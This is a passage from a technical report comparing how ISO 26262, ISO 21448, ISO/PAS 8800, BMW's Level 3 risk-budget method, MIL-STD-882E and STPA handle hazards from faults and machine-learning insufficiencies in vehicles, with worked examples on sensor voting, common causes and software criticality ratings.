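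The paper leaves testing the monitor for later, and the monitor may be less independent of the network than it looks, because both use voltage. If the voltage sensor sticks at a low reading during charging, both receive the same false value, and only the temperature can reveal the problem, possibly after the battery has started to overheat. The experiments did not reproduce this common cause because they used stuck bits, which change each new reading, whereas a stuck sensor repeats the same plausible one.

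### What falls between the documents

The table below is the author's reading of the three scopes, applied to one fault and one insufficiency from each case.

| Problem | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module mistakes a parallel road for a motorway | Outside its scope | Covered | Covered once the module has a safety requirement |
| A bit flip in the module's chip causes the same mistake | Covered, but QM adds no requirement | Outside its scope | Covered once the module has a safety requirement |
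| Voltage sensor sticks | Covered | Outside its scope | Covers the network's response |
| Network underestimates the charge of an ageing battery | Depends on whether this counts as a malfunction | Outside its scope without complex sensors | Covered, but another document must identify the hazard |

In the hands-off case, the bit flip is the easiest problem to overlook. Abbaspour and colleagues note that the chips running such networks are often QM components themselves, so ISO 26262 sets no safety requirement for them. ISO 21448 excludes faults that belong to ISO 26262. The bit flip and the learning defect lead to the same collision, but an analyst who follows the two documents separately may never add their probabilities. BMW's engineers have criticised this division and used a single risk budget for one of their cars.

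It is harder to say which document covers the ageing battery. Suppose the network was trained on new cells and underestimates the charge of old ones, although every part works as designed. ISO 26262 covers fire and heat only if a malfunction directly causes them. An analyst will therefore include this hazard if they regard the bad estimate as a systematic fault, but can leave it out if they regard it as nominal performance. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network's error but relies on another analysis to identify the hazard first.

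Engineers can avoid both gaps by describing the hazard before its cause, for example "hands-off driving is active on an unsuitable road" or "charging continues when the battery is full". Both Qualcomm analyses gave the same severity (S2) and controllability (C2) ratings, so they could have started from one shared list of hazards with little loss.

### Revisions under way

ISO is revising all three documents. The current edition of ISO 26262 is the second, from December 2018. On 14 October 2026, 12-week ballots opened on the drafts of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, about hardware, and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, about supporting processes. *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, shows that the part containing the hazard analysis will be renamed "Product development at the item level".

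ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, published in June 2022, and ISO began studying a working draft of the second on 3 July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 and marked for revision in February 2026, is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. ISO has dropped a plan to split it into two such specifications, and on 7 October registered two parts of a full standard instead. Part 1 of *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will define terms and concepts, Part 2 will set general requirements, and later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning.

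The division looks likely to remain. The draft hardware part of ISO 26262 still excludes nominal performance, and the scope listed for the new ISO 21448 still excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers.

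## BMW's Level 3 car and its single risk budget

In developing Personal Pilot L3, BMW's engineers tried to bring malfunctions and functional insufficiencies back into one analysis. The system, an option for the 7 Series, drove the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, drivers may look away from the road but must take over when the car alerts them. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method BMW used to develop the system and get it approved. Its authors come from BMW, the firms Exida and Eracons, and the Technical University of Munich.

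Analysing the two kinds of problem separately works fairly well when the driver is attentive. In Werling and colleagues' example of a lane-keeping system, nobody could hold the car against a violent steering command, so engineers cap the steering force, which requires no cameras or machine learning. The driver can correct gentler errors, and road tests can show that these are rare enough, for instance no more than one every 1,000 hours. But if the driver is reading email, a gentle drift out of the lane can be as dangerous as a violent one. No simple limiter protects against a gentle drift, so the perception and control software must be both free of serious faults and accurate enough.

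### One list of hazards, whatever the cause

The analysts start by pairing traffic scenarios with things the car should not do in them, such as braking hard for no reason. This braking could come from a null pointer (a programming mistake where code follows a reference to nothing), a bit flip in the hardware, or a classifier that takes something harmless for an obstacle. The remaining error of a Kalman filter, which estimates positions and speeds from noisy measurements, could also cause it. The driver behind has the same time to react in all four cases, so the analysts enter the behaviour once and consider its causes later.

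Werling and colleagues justify this by pointing out that, for most dangerous behaviours of a Level 3 car, no type of cause can be ruled out. Separate analyses would therefore produce nearly the same list twice and might rate the same event differently.

Ignoring causes also keeps the list of hazards short. Rain makes the car more likely to brake too late, but in this scheme it doesn't change what happens when the car hits an obstacle. The analysts can therefore leave rain out of the list and account for it when they estimate how often the car brakes too late.

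The list of scenarios may still be incomplete. The team searches for scenarios using a layered description of the traffic environment, a model of the car's intended behaviour and data from cars on the road, but says that no approach it knows of can be claimed to find them all. The calculated risk omits any scenario missing from the list, just as the delivery robot's fault tree omitted the wet ramp.

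### Fewer injuries than human drivers

The limit for the whole system comes from accident statistics:

k × injury rate of the system < injury rate of human drivers.

The safety factor k is greater than 1, and the rule must hold separately for injuries of any severity, for severe or fatal injuries, and for deaths. In the worked example, human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours. Before applying k, the limit for severe or fatal injuries is therefore 150 per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which hardware engineers would call 150 FIT.

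ISO 26262 grades each hazard separately and sets no budget for their total risk, so a car with 100 hazards could meet the standard for every one of them and still injure too many people overall. With a single budget, the developers have to add up the risks from all the hazards.

The comparison is only fair if both sets of figures include the same types of crashes. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and that the automated system cannot prevent, so the human figures should leave out equivalent collisions. The benchmark also depends on the operating domain. Restricting the car to safer roads reduces its risk, but human drivers have fewer accidents there too, so the limit becomes stricter.

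An average can also hide a trade of one kind of accident for another. A car that prevented ten rear-end injuries but caused one injury that no attentive driver would have caused would satisfy the rule. Many people would accept that trade, but the injured person's family or a regulator might not.

### Short events and continuous driving

To divide the budget among hazards, the team uses two formulas. One is for short events that demand a reaction, such as a car cutting in:

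injuries per hour = events per hour × P(dangerous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury).

The other is for situations that last, such as following a truck, where the system could fail at any moment:

injuries per hour = share of driving time × dangerous behaviours per hour × P(collision) × P(injury).

Each probability is conditional on the preceding event. For short events, the analysts first assume that the car never reacts, which makes the probability of dangerous behaviour 1. If the resulting risk is a tiny part of the budget, they accept it. Otherwise they change the product or require the car to deal with the scenario.

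| Scenario | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe or fatal injuries per hour if the car never reacts | Accept the risk |
| The car changes lanes at the wrong moment | Would need an unrealistically low failure rate | Remove automatic lane changes |
| A stopped vehicle sticks out into the lane | 0.002 deaths per hour if the car never reacts | Require the car to avoid it |

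The falling tree uses 0.4% of the example budget for severe and fatal injuries, so 250 hazards of the same size would use all of it. The team bases this estimate on a single reported incident on German motorways in ten years and doubles the figure to be cautious.

In the third scenario, the vehicle ahead steers around one that has stopped between two lanes. If the BMW carries on in the middle of its lane, it hits the stopped vehicle. Fleet data in the example put this at once every 50 hours, and one such collision in ten is fatal. The developers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human total, so the car may fail to react in at most

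10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of encounters, or one in two million.

Under ISO 26262, the same hazard gets exposure E2, controllability C3 and severity S3, which makes it ASIL B, the second-lowest of four grades. One failure in two million encounters, at one encounter every 50 hours, is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. That rate is on the border between the two most demanding of the four levels in IEC 61508. The two scales are not equivalent, but the difference supports the team's complaint that the ASIL table gives only a rough idea of the risk.

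### Three sensors and a vote

To show a failure rate of one in two million by testing the whole car, engineers would need about two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. The example design therefore uses three separate channels, one each for camera, radar and lidar. Each channel has its own neural network, trained on its own data. The car makes an emergency stop when at least two channels request it, so a miss or false alarm in only one channel cannot change the outcome.

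Suppose the engineers record 1,000 representative encounters, and the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. The team estimates each sensor's miss probability as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2).

This formula starts from the assumption that every miss probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and then updates it with the data. A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters therefore gets 1/1002 instead of zero. The other two get 2/1002 and 3/1002. (A later example in the framework prints these fractions as decimals that are ten times too small.)

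The vote fails when at least two sensors miss. If the sensors are independent, the probability is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

The last term corrects for triple misses, which appear in all three pairs but should count only once. The pairs add up to (2 + 3 + 6) / 1002², and the last term is negligible, so the vote fails in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters.

Testing the complete system as a black box would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, compared with 1,000 when testing the sensors separately. The estimate is still 22 times too high for the blocked lane, but better sensors could meet the target without an impossible amount of testing. Three independent sensors would be enough if each missed one obstacle in about 2,450.

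The 1,000 encounters cannot show that the sensors are independent, though. Even if no two sensors missed the same obstacle, the team's formula gives a simultaneous miss a probability of 1/1002, about 91 times the figure calculated for the vote. The hundredfold reduction in test data comes entirely from assuming independence.

### Spray that blinds two sensors

This example is the author's, not BMW's. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves heavy spray from a wet road. In spray, the camera and the lidar each miss the obstacle half the time, independently of each other, while the radar is unaffected. Each sensor's overall miss rate is the same as before, so the camera and the lidar must miss slightly less often in dry conditions.

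| | Share of encounters | Vote fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 0.001 | about 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| No spray | 0.999 | about 0.000007 | 0.000007 |
| Total | 1 | – | 0.00026 |

The vote now fails about once in 3,900 encounters, 24 times as often as it would if the misses were independent, even though the three separate miss rates have not changed.

Testing might not reveal the problem either. Even if the 1,000 test encounters included the right share of spray, there would be a 77% chance that the vote never failed. Improving how well the sensors work in dry weather would hardly help, because 97% of the failures happen in spray. The engineers would have to add a sensor that works in spray, or have the car detect spray and hand over to the driver.

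Sensors can share causes of error other than weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that algorithms for combining sensor data often assume independent errors. This assumption works well enough when the sun blinds a camera but not the radar. It can fail when software freezes or delays the data before they are combined, or when a calibration error shifts positions while every sensor still appears to work normally.

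All three channels in BMW's simplified example share an input, the car's own speed, which they use to calculate a safe distance. The example ignores errors in that speed. If the reading is 5% too low at 60 km/h, each channel will underestimate the braking distance by almost 10%. Without a safety margin, the car would hit the obstacle at about 19 km/h, even though all three sensors had detected it and voted correctly.

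### Finding the shared causes

In their full method, Werling and colleagues test the independence assumption. Specialists first list everything that might affect each sensor or the brakes. The team then tests these factors on a track, varying several of them together.

An artificial example shows why combinations of factors matter. Engineers want to know whether the distance at which a sensor detects the stopped vehicle depends on that vehicle's offset and angle, the approaching car's speed, and rain. In 100 tests that change one factor at a time, they find that offset and speed matter. In 96 tests that cover all 16 combinations of high and low values, they find that angle matters too.

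The known formula the team used to generate the data explains the difference. The angle has no effect at low speed, because its direct effect and its interaction with speed cancel out, but at high speed the two add up to a large effect. Changing the angle only at low speed would not have revealed this effect.

The team keeps a factor in the model if it affects several sensors, even if its effect on each one is weak. An engineer working on a single sensor might reasonably drop it, since most of that sensor's errors have other causes. But a weak factor that acts on two sensors together can matter more to the vote than a strong one that acts on only one.

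The next step is to draw a Bayesian network, in which arrows connect each factor to whatever it influences. A model that treats rain's effects on detection and braking separately, for example, will underestimate how often the car both detects an obstacle late and needs longer to stop. Slippery roads can also make a safeguard fail, because a car that tries to stop in its lane after losing steering control relies on the same poor grip.

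Trucks can be harder to track because of their length, and they are also more dangerous to hit. If a 2.5-tonne car hits a stationary 20-tonne truck at 27 km/h and the two then move together, the car's speed changes by 24 km/h. Hitting a stationary 1.5-tonne car in the same way would change its speed by 10 km/h. Multiplying an average detection rate by an average injury rate would leave out this connection between tracking difficulty and crash severity.

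Fault trees are still useful early in development, but their events are normally binary, while a Bayesian network can also handle quantities such as distance and speed. If the team identifies a shared cause with separate states, it can split the test data by state and estimate the miss rates in each. In the spray example, this would reveal the problem, provided the data included enough encounters in spray and they were labelled as such.

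The last condition is hard to guarantee. In one example, three known factors explain about half of the variation in a sensor's detection distance, measured on a logarithmic scale. The simulation treats the rest as independent noise. If unrecorded spray causes part of that noise in two sensors, the model again underestimates simultaneous errors. The team has found that the camera's leftover errors in position and speed are related, and suggests modelling such relationships when they appear.

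### Simulating a hundred thousand encounters

Once the network is complete, a computer draws random encounters from it. For the blocked lane, each encounter has an obstacle, a speed and three detection distances, chosen so that related quantities vary together. The simulation then calculates whether the car stops:

1. Calculate the distance at which the car should start to react: speed² / (2 × deceleration) + speed × delay + safety margin.
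2. For each sensor, take the shorter of that distance and the distance at which it detected the obstacle.
3. Take the middle of the three results, because the second request triggers the brakes.
4. Subtract the distance travelled during the delay and the actual control error.
5. Calculate the impact speed: √(speed² − 2 × deceleration × remaining distance).

In an example with invented numbers, the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), brakes at 7 m/s², has a delay of half a second and uses a margin of 1 metre. It should react when it is 24.6 metres from the obstacle. The three sensors detect the obstacle at 40, 20 and 12 metres, so the majority vote comes at 20 metres. After the delay and a control error of half a metre, 12 metres are left for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 27 km/h.

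The simulation accounts for the car having lost half its speed before impact in this encounter. It uses the impact speed and the weights of both vehicles to estimate the chance that someone is injured. A fault tree with only two outcomes, "detected in time" and "missed", would count the encounter as a complete failure because two sensors were late.

In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters give a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, the rate is 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The rate from this one scenario is more than seven times the limit for the whole system.

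The published margin of error, about 19% either way, covers only the randomness of the simulation and does not account for wrong arrows in the network. A run of 100,000 is also too short to measure the worst events well. If a vote fails completely 1.1 times in 100,000, the run would contain only about one such failure. Werling and colleagues note that an efficient version can process millions of encounters, and that rare events may need special sampling methods.

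### Deciding what to change

In the example, a sensitivity analysis shows that the car's speed affects the risk more than any other input. At higher speeds, all three sensors detect the obstacle later and the car needs more room to brake, so speed is a shared cause. More accurate control would make little difference to the risk.

Much of the delay comes from software that waits for a detection to persist before acting on it. The team decides against removing this wait, because that would cause more false braking, and against lowering the maximum speed, because that would make the system unavailable too often.

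In the fleet data, vehicles usually stick out into the lane because traffic in the next lane has stopped. A third possibility is therefore to limit how much faster the car drives than neighbouring vehicles. The engineers vary this limit in the simulation until the risk fits the budget while the system stays convenient enough to use. The example does not report the final risk, so readers cannot check how well the limit works.

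Uber faced the same conflict when it added a one-second pause to prevent false braking. BMW's method measures both sides of the conflict in the same units, though it does not remove the conflict. BMW lists needless braking as a separate hazard with its own share of the risk budget. If a change prevents collisions with stopped vehicles but causes more rear-end collisions, the team will see the risk fall for one hazard and rise for another, but only if it reruns all the affected scenarios after every change.

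### Watching the cars on the road

BMW planned to watch for differences between the model and real traffic after release. For example, a team working around the clock would review every emergency stop manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If the stops clustered on one stretch of road, the team would immediately switch the system off there. The same approach might have limited Waymo's incidents at closed freeways.

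Monitoring can test the inputs to the risk calculation much sooner than it can test the injury rate. To show with 95% confidence that a system causes fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour, a fleet would need to drive about 20 million hours without such an injury. If 10,000 cars each used the system for 50 hours a year, that would take 40 years. At the example's rate, the same cars would meet a blocked lane about 10,000 times a year, so BMW could find out fairly quickly whether such encounters were more common than expected.

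Werling and colleagues report that Personal Pilot was performing within expectations. They give no figures for hours of use, failures or injuries, and at least one of them worked for BMW at the time.

### What the budget leaves out

The hazard list includes hazards regardless of their cause, but the simulation's random variables represent only functional insufficiencies, such as late detection or inaccurate control. The engineers follow ISO 26262 for hardware and software faults, and also use ISO/PAS 8800 when developing learned components. They then treat the remaining faults as acceptably rare.

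The team leaves out software faults because they have no agreed probability. At higher integrity levels, however, ISO 26262 already requires a numerical estimate of random hardware failures, which engineers could convert into an estimate of injuries and add to the same budget. The standard does not require that estimate for an ASIL B hazard such as the blocked lane, so engineers need not quantify either hardware or software faults for that hazard.

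Meeting ISO 26262 doesn't make hardware failures negligible in the risk budget. The standard's limit for random hardware failures at ASIL D is 10⁻⁸ per hour, which happens to equal the example's death rate for human drivers. Most such failures would not kill anyone, but analysts have to estimate the fraction that would before leaving them out of the budget.

Faults can also weaken the vote without causing an accident. Suppose the best of the three sensors has failed unnoticed. The other two must now both detect the obstacle, and the vote fails about once in 200 encounters. If this hidden failure is present in one in 1,000 encounters, it adds about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the original failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of 45%. BMW's example assumes that monitors detect failed components and start a handover or a safe stop. That may well be true of most failures, but the calculation should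 then include the rate at which monitors miss them.

Werling and colleagues recognise part of this gap. ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a demanding requirement between redundant parts and develop each to a lower integrity level, but only if each part can meet the requirement alone. A sensor that sometimes misses an obstacle cannot, so the team had to keep the original integrity level for each channel. They suggest analysing numerically how software faults and performance limits interact, but say the industry would first have to agree on the assumptions.

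The team chose the published numbers to explain the method and warns that this made them less realistic, so they are not evidence about the actual car. The real system also had a somewhat more complicated architecture. Outsiders can therefore assess only the method, although a regulator would have seen BMW's own data.

### The criticism of the ISO documents

The team objects mainly that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to correct every error they identify, which is impossible for a perception system. If the requirement is to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within one metre, enough testing will reveal a violation, however good the system is. The standard allows some remaining probability of failure from random hardware faults but has no comparable allowance for a detector.

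ISO 21448 does allow for such errors. For Level 3 and above, it suggests that developers start from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and use it to derive performance targets for the components. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard does not explain how to do this, and that it mentions the simulations and sensitivity analyses they consider essential without going into detail. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already derived the targets for the AI component. Werling and colleagues add that keeping separate analyses consistent takes extra work and can leave gaps in responsibility.

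They also object to the acceptable risk implicit in the ASIL table, which is the same for every operating domain and every hazard, however many hazards the product has. The ASIL generally rises with the hours people use the system each year, whereas a comparison with human drivers applies equally to every hour. They propose stating the acceptable risk openly and linking each integrity level to a range of failure probabilities, as IEC 61508 does.

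Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023) independently support part of this in *Risk Management Core*. They argue that car standards manage risk implicitly, which makes the standards hard to connect to the explicit acceptance criteria that Level 3 manufacturers must set. Kirschbaum works at Bosch, a major supplier of car electronics.

The ISO committees do not appear to have replied publicly to BMW's criticism. ISO's reason for the separation is that faults and insufficiencies need different measures. BMW's method largely supports this, since the team uses development processes against software faults and simulation against detection errors. Separate hazard lists are much harder to justify on the same grounds, because the measures are chosen after the hazards are identified.

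One advantage of hidden criteria may be that a fixed table gives a team under pressure to release a product less room to talk itself into an optimistic probability. But the table's exposure and controllability ratings are also judgements, as the Qualcomm example showed, and a published calculation at least lets others challenge the judgements in it.

### Withdrawn from sale

BMW no longer sells the system. In February, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW planned to drop the system from the updated 7 Series, after Mercedes-Benz discontinued its own. BMW confirmed the decision in March and said that demand was too low to make a profit, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). The option had cost €5,110 in Germany and did not work in rain, in construction zones or below 3°C.

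Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3* cites a BMW overview according to which the company offered Level 3 from 2024 to mid-2026. It also reports that BMW's development chief, Joachim Post, thinks not every customer will pay for the additional sensors and safety architecture. In November, Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) also gave weak demand as the reason and reported that development was continuing. None of these reports mentions a safety problem.

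The restrictions that made the car easier to analyse probably also made it harder to sell. BMW's replacement, which costs €1,450 on the iX3, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road, so the safety argument again includes the driver.

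## The US military standard for hardware, software and AI hazards

BMW's engineers listed every hazard once but left software faults out of the final calculation because those faults have no agreed probability. The US Department of Defense's standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, includes software. It rates hardware by probability and software by how much of the machine it controls.

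The standard separates each hazard from its trigger, which it calls a "causal factor", so it starts from one list of hazards, whatever their causes. It also warns that "mitigation measures optimized for only one discipline may create hazards in other disciplines". Uber's one-second pause fits this description.

In an example invented for this report, an uncrewed ground vehicle carries supplies around an army base at 10 metres a second (22 mph). A machine learning model detects people in its camera images, conventional software decides when to brake, and a remote operator watches the video. The hazard is that the vehicle gets too close to a person to stop before hitting them.

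### Rating a brake failure

Analysts first rate severity. The worst of the four categories, Catastrophic, includes any accident that could kill, so it applies here. They then choose one of six probability levels. The standard describes these in words, and an appendix gives example ranges:

| Probability over the vehicle's life | Example range | Risk if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | At least 1 in 10 | High |
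| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium |
| Eliminated | Cannot happen | Eliminated |

Suppose the brake actuator has a failure rate of 500 FIT (0.0000005 failures per hour) and the vehicle operates for 10,000 hours over its life. The chance that the actuator fails in that time is 0.0000005 × 10,000 = 0.005. If one failure in 100 happens with a person just ahead and kills them, the probability of a death is 0.00005, or one in 20,000. The standard classes this probability as Remote, which makes the risk Serious.

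A second brake that works 99 times out of 100 would reduce the probability to one in two million and the risk to Medium. Halving the actuator's failure rate would leave both the probability level and the risk level unchanged, because the Remote level covers a thousandfold range of probabilities.

The vehicle may operate near people under any of these ratings, but only after an official with the right authority accepts the risk. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must also agree.

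The standard also ranks safety measures from most to least preferred: removing the hazard, changing the design, adding a protective device, adding a warning, and relying on procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone against a hazard that can kill. Uber came close to doing that at Tempe, where it relied on an operator to watch the road.

### Rating software by how much it controls

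The standard states that engineers cannot estimate software reliability in the same way as hardware reliability. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, quotes this passage and explains that analysts instead combine severity with a software control category to get a criticality index. The index determines the level of rigour, which is how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software.

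The categories depend on what else could prevent the accident. In the wording reproduced by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, software is "autonomous" if it controls hardware with no possibility of "predetermined safe detection and intervention". These are four versions of the supply vehicle:

| Control category | Version of the vehicle | Index if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The driving software alone controls the brake | 1 |
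| 2. Semi-autonomous | A separate radar has time to stop the vehicle if the software does not | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | The vehicle moves only if another controller confirms the command, and several independent mechanisms can stop it | 2 |
| 4. Influential | A person drives, and the software only highlights people on the screen | 3 |

A fifth category covers software that has no effect on safety.

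For index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Index 2 does not require the code analysis, and index 3 does not require the design analysis either. If a programme does not do the required work, it must record the software's contribution as High risk for index 1, Serious for index 2 and Medium for index 3.

The grades don't follow the risk closely. Adding the radar in the second row might prevent 99% of collisions, but the index stays at 1. The further changes in the third row might prevent only a few more, though they remove the need to analyse the code.

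According to another NDIA presentation, the military's joint software safety handbook says that analysts who still want to put software in a fault tree must set the probability of a software error to 1 unless analysis or other assurance supports a lower figure. Under an AND gate, a probability of 1 gives the software no credit for preventing the hazard. Under an OR gate, it makes the hazard certain, so the tree is of little use until someone has analysed the software. The delivery robot's fault tree went to the opposite extreme by leaving out the wet ramp.

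### A detector under rules written for code

The standard defines software as a combination of computer instructions and data, so a neural network's weights are software. If only the detector and the driving software control the brake, they are in category 1 and need the full analysis. The detector fits the standard poorly in two ways.

First, a level of rigour is meant to give confidence that a function "will perform as required". Engineers can require the detector to miss no more than one person in 10,000 and test whether it meets that requirement. But they have no complete specification to check each part of the network against, as Salay and colleagues pointed out about ISO 26262.

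Second, analysing a neural network's code shows very little about how well the network works. The usual test for the most critical code is modified condition/decision coverage, which checks that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose the vehicle brakes if a person is in its path AND less than 15 metres away. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds, and a single image can run nearly every line. Full coverage would show that the arithmetic runs, but not that the weights enable the network to recognise a soldier in camouflage.

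Engineers can, however, measure the detector's error rate. Suppose the vehicle has to brake for 5,000 people during its life and the detector misses one in 10,000. The detector would then miss 0.5 people on average. If one miss in 100 ends in a death, the probability of a death is about 0.005, a hundred times higher than for the brake actuator. That probability is Occasional on the hardware scale, so the risk is High.

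If better training reduced the miss rate to one in 100,000, the risk would fall to Serious on the same scale. The criticality index would stay at 1 because it depends on the detector's control over the vehicle, not its accuracy. Nothing in the standard prevents analysts from recording both results. Under the standard, representative measurements are generally preferable to verbal estimates where they exist. Recording both seems sensible for a learned component, because the index determines how much scrutiny the detector gets and the miss rate helps to show whether it is good enough.

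### What Navy engineers proposed

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) applies the standard to an imaginary system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages. A neural network trained largely on synthetic images recognises the recipient, and giving a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic.

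They found a gap in the standard where index 1 requires a code analysis that probably nobody can complete for a learned function. They found no gap in the earlier steps, which assign severity, control category and index, because none of these depends on whether a function uses machine learning. Until better techniques exist, they recommend giving learned functions less control. For a function whose failure could kill someone, they recommend aiming for control category 3, which lowers the index to 2.

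Their six recommendations mostly consist of questions for developers. Applied to the supply vehicle, the main ones would look like this:

| Question | Answer for the person detector |
|---|---|
| Did developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of all possible cases? | Yes. Its training images are only a sample, so it needs special scrutiny. |
| Could conventional code do the job? | Not recognise people in images, but conventional code could process radar signals and stop for any large object. |
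| Does it have to act alone? | No. The radar can stop the vehicle too. |
| Could corrupted inputs call for more training data? | Yes. The camera may drop or blur images. |
| Do the training data match the conditions of use? | Only if they include the base's weather, clothing and vehicles. |

The first question applies to more than neural networks. The friction value in the braking software is also based on a sample if engineers set it from tests on a few surfaces. This wider scope could be an advantage, since it would draw attention to the wet ramp that the delivery robot's developers overlooked.

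The fourth question is the most useful for analysing failures together, because it makes the hardware engineers and the detector's developers discuss the camera's faults before they decide on the training data.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Index 2 still requires a design analysis, and it isn't clear what that would involve for a neural network. A lower category also depends on independent backups, but mud on the front of the vehicle could cover both the camera and the radar. The robot system was imaginary and still under development, so the exercise shows that the questions are workable but not that they prevent accidents.

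*Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a presentation of the speaker's own views, describes Nagy's later work, which sets out 14 tasks for learned functions. The tasks cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. Which tasks apply depends on how much confidence a programme needs.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) also relies on limiting the network's control. The regulator says in a notice that AI's detailed requirements and their verification may create risks that are hard to quantify, and that it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation", meaning protection from the design of the surrounding system.

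### A revision that has been slow to arrive

The Air Force drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021. According to Green, its cover letter called the current guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft included some AI safety tasks for contractors, but its criticality matrix and index for AI were unfinished.

The Department then set up a joint working group to decide whether to revise the standard, replace it with an industry one or cancel it. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical team had identified 62 gaps. The Air Force would prepare 882F only if the working group recommended it and a standards council approved it. Some changes might wait for a later edition, 882G.

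The only published change to the standard so far, from September 2023, concerns harm to civilians. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) still listed the version with this change as current in June 2026.

The software guidance is also out of date. The joint handbook dates from 2010. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) lists 13 main tasks, including code analysis, but none is specific to machine learning. A separate Department of Defense guide to unmanned systems (2023) does have sections on "deterministic checkpoints" and "safe machine learning".

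The standard still applies to AI. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, states that programmes must assess the hazards of AI and autonomy as part of the normal process. However, there is no agreed level of rigour for these assessments.

### STPA on the same vehicle

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the vehicle's commands, so it avoids the question of how to rate each kind of component. In their MIT master's thesis, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) explain that STPA is based on the work of their supervisor, Nancy Leveson. Her theory treats accidents as a control problem. They happen when a system does not enforce a safety constraint, such as an aircraft's minimum distance from the ground, which can happen even if no component has failed.

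STPA has four steps. The first is to decide which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them. For the supply vehicle, the losses are an injured person, a damaged vehicle and undelivered supplies. The main hazard is still that the vehicle is too close to a person to stop in time, so the constraint is that it must always keep its stopping distance.

The second step is to draw the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up:

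```
Remote operator
   │ route, speed limit, stop        ▲ video, position, warnings
   ▼                                 │
Driving software
   │ brake, throttle, steering       ▲ detected people, speed, brake pressure
   ▼                                 │
Vehicle and its surroundings
```

Each controller has a control algorithm, the rules it uses to choose commands, and a process model, its current picture of what it controls. The detector supplies part of the driving software's process model. The operator's process model is based on video that may be late or unclear. STPA therefore also covers operator commands that cause the hazard, such as the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin.

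The third step is to ask when each command would be unsafe. At 10 m/s, with a normal delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 3 + 10 = 13 metres to stop. For the brake command, the answers are:

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | A person is in the vehicle's path, but the software does not brake |
| Given wrongly | The software brakes hard for a shadow while a truck follows closely |
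| Given too late | The person is less than 13 metres away when the software brakes |
| Stopped too soon | The software releases the brake while the person is still in front of the vehicle or underneath it |

The last row would have covered the Cruise accident.

### Four causes of late braking

In the fourth step, analysts work out how each unsafe command could arise. They also look for ways the vehicle could carry out a safe command badly, so the analysis covers worn parts as well as wrong decisions.

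Suppose the software brakes when a person in the vehicle's path is 15 metres away, which leaves a margin of 2 metres. A soldier steps out from behind a parked truck exactly 15 metres ahead and stands still. Any of these four problems would use up 5 metres before the brakes take effect:

| Cause | Part of the control loop | What happens | Rating under MIL-STD-882E | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
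| Worn actuator | Carrying out the command | The brakes respond 0.5 seconds late | Severity and probability | Time the brakes at every start-up |
| Delayed message | Feedback | The detection spends 0.5 seconds in a queue | Criticality index, or probability if a faulty connector causes the delay | Check time stamps and slow down if data are old |
| Control rule | Control algorithm | The software waits for six detections in a row, at 10 images a second | Criticality index | Start braking gently at the first detection |
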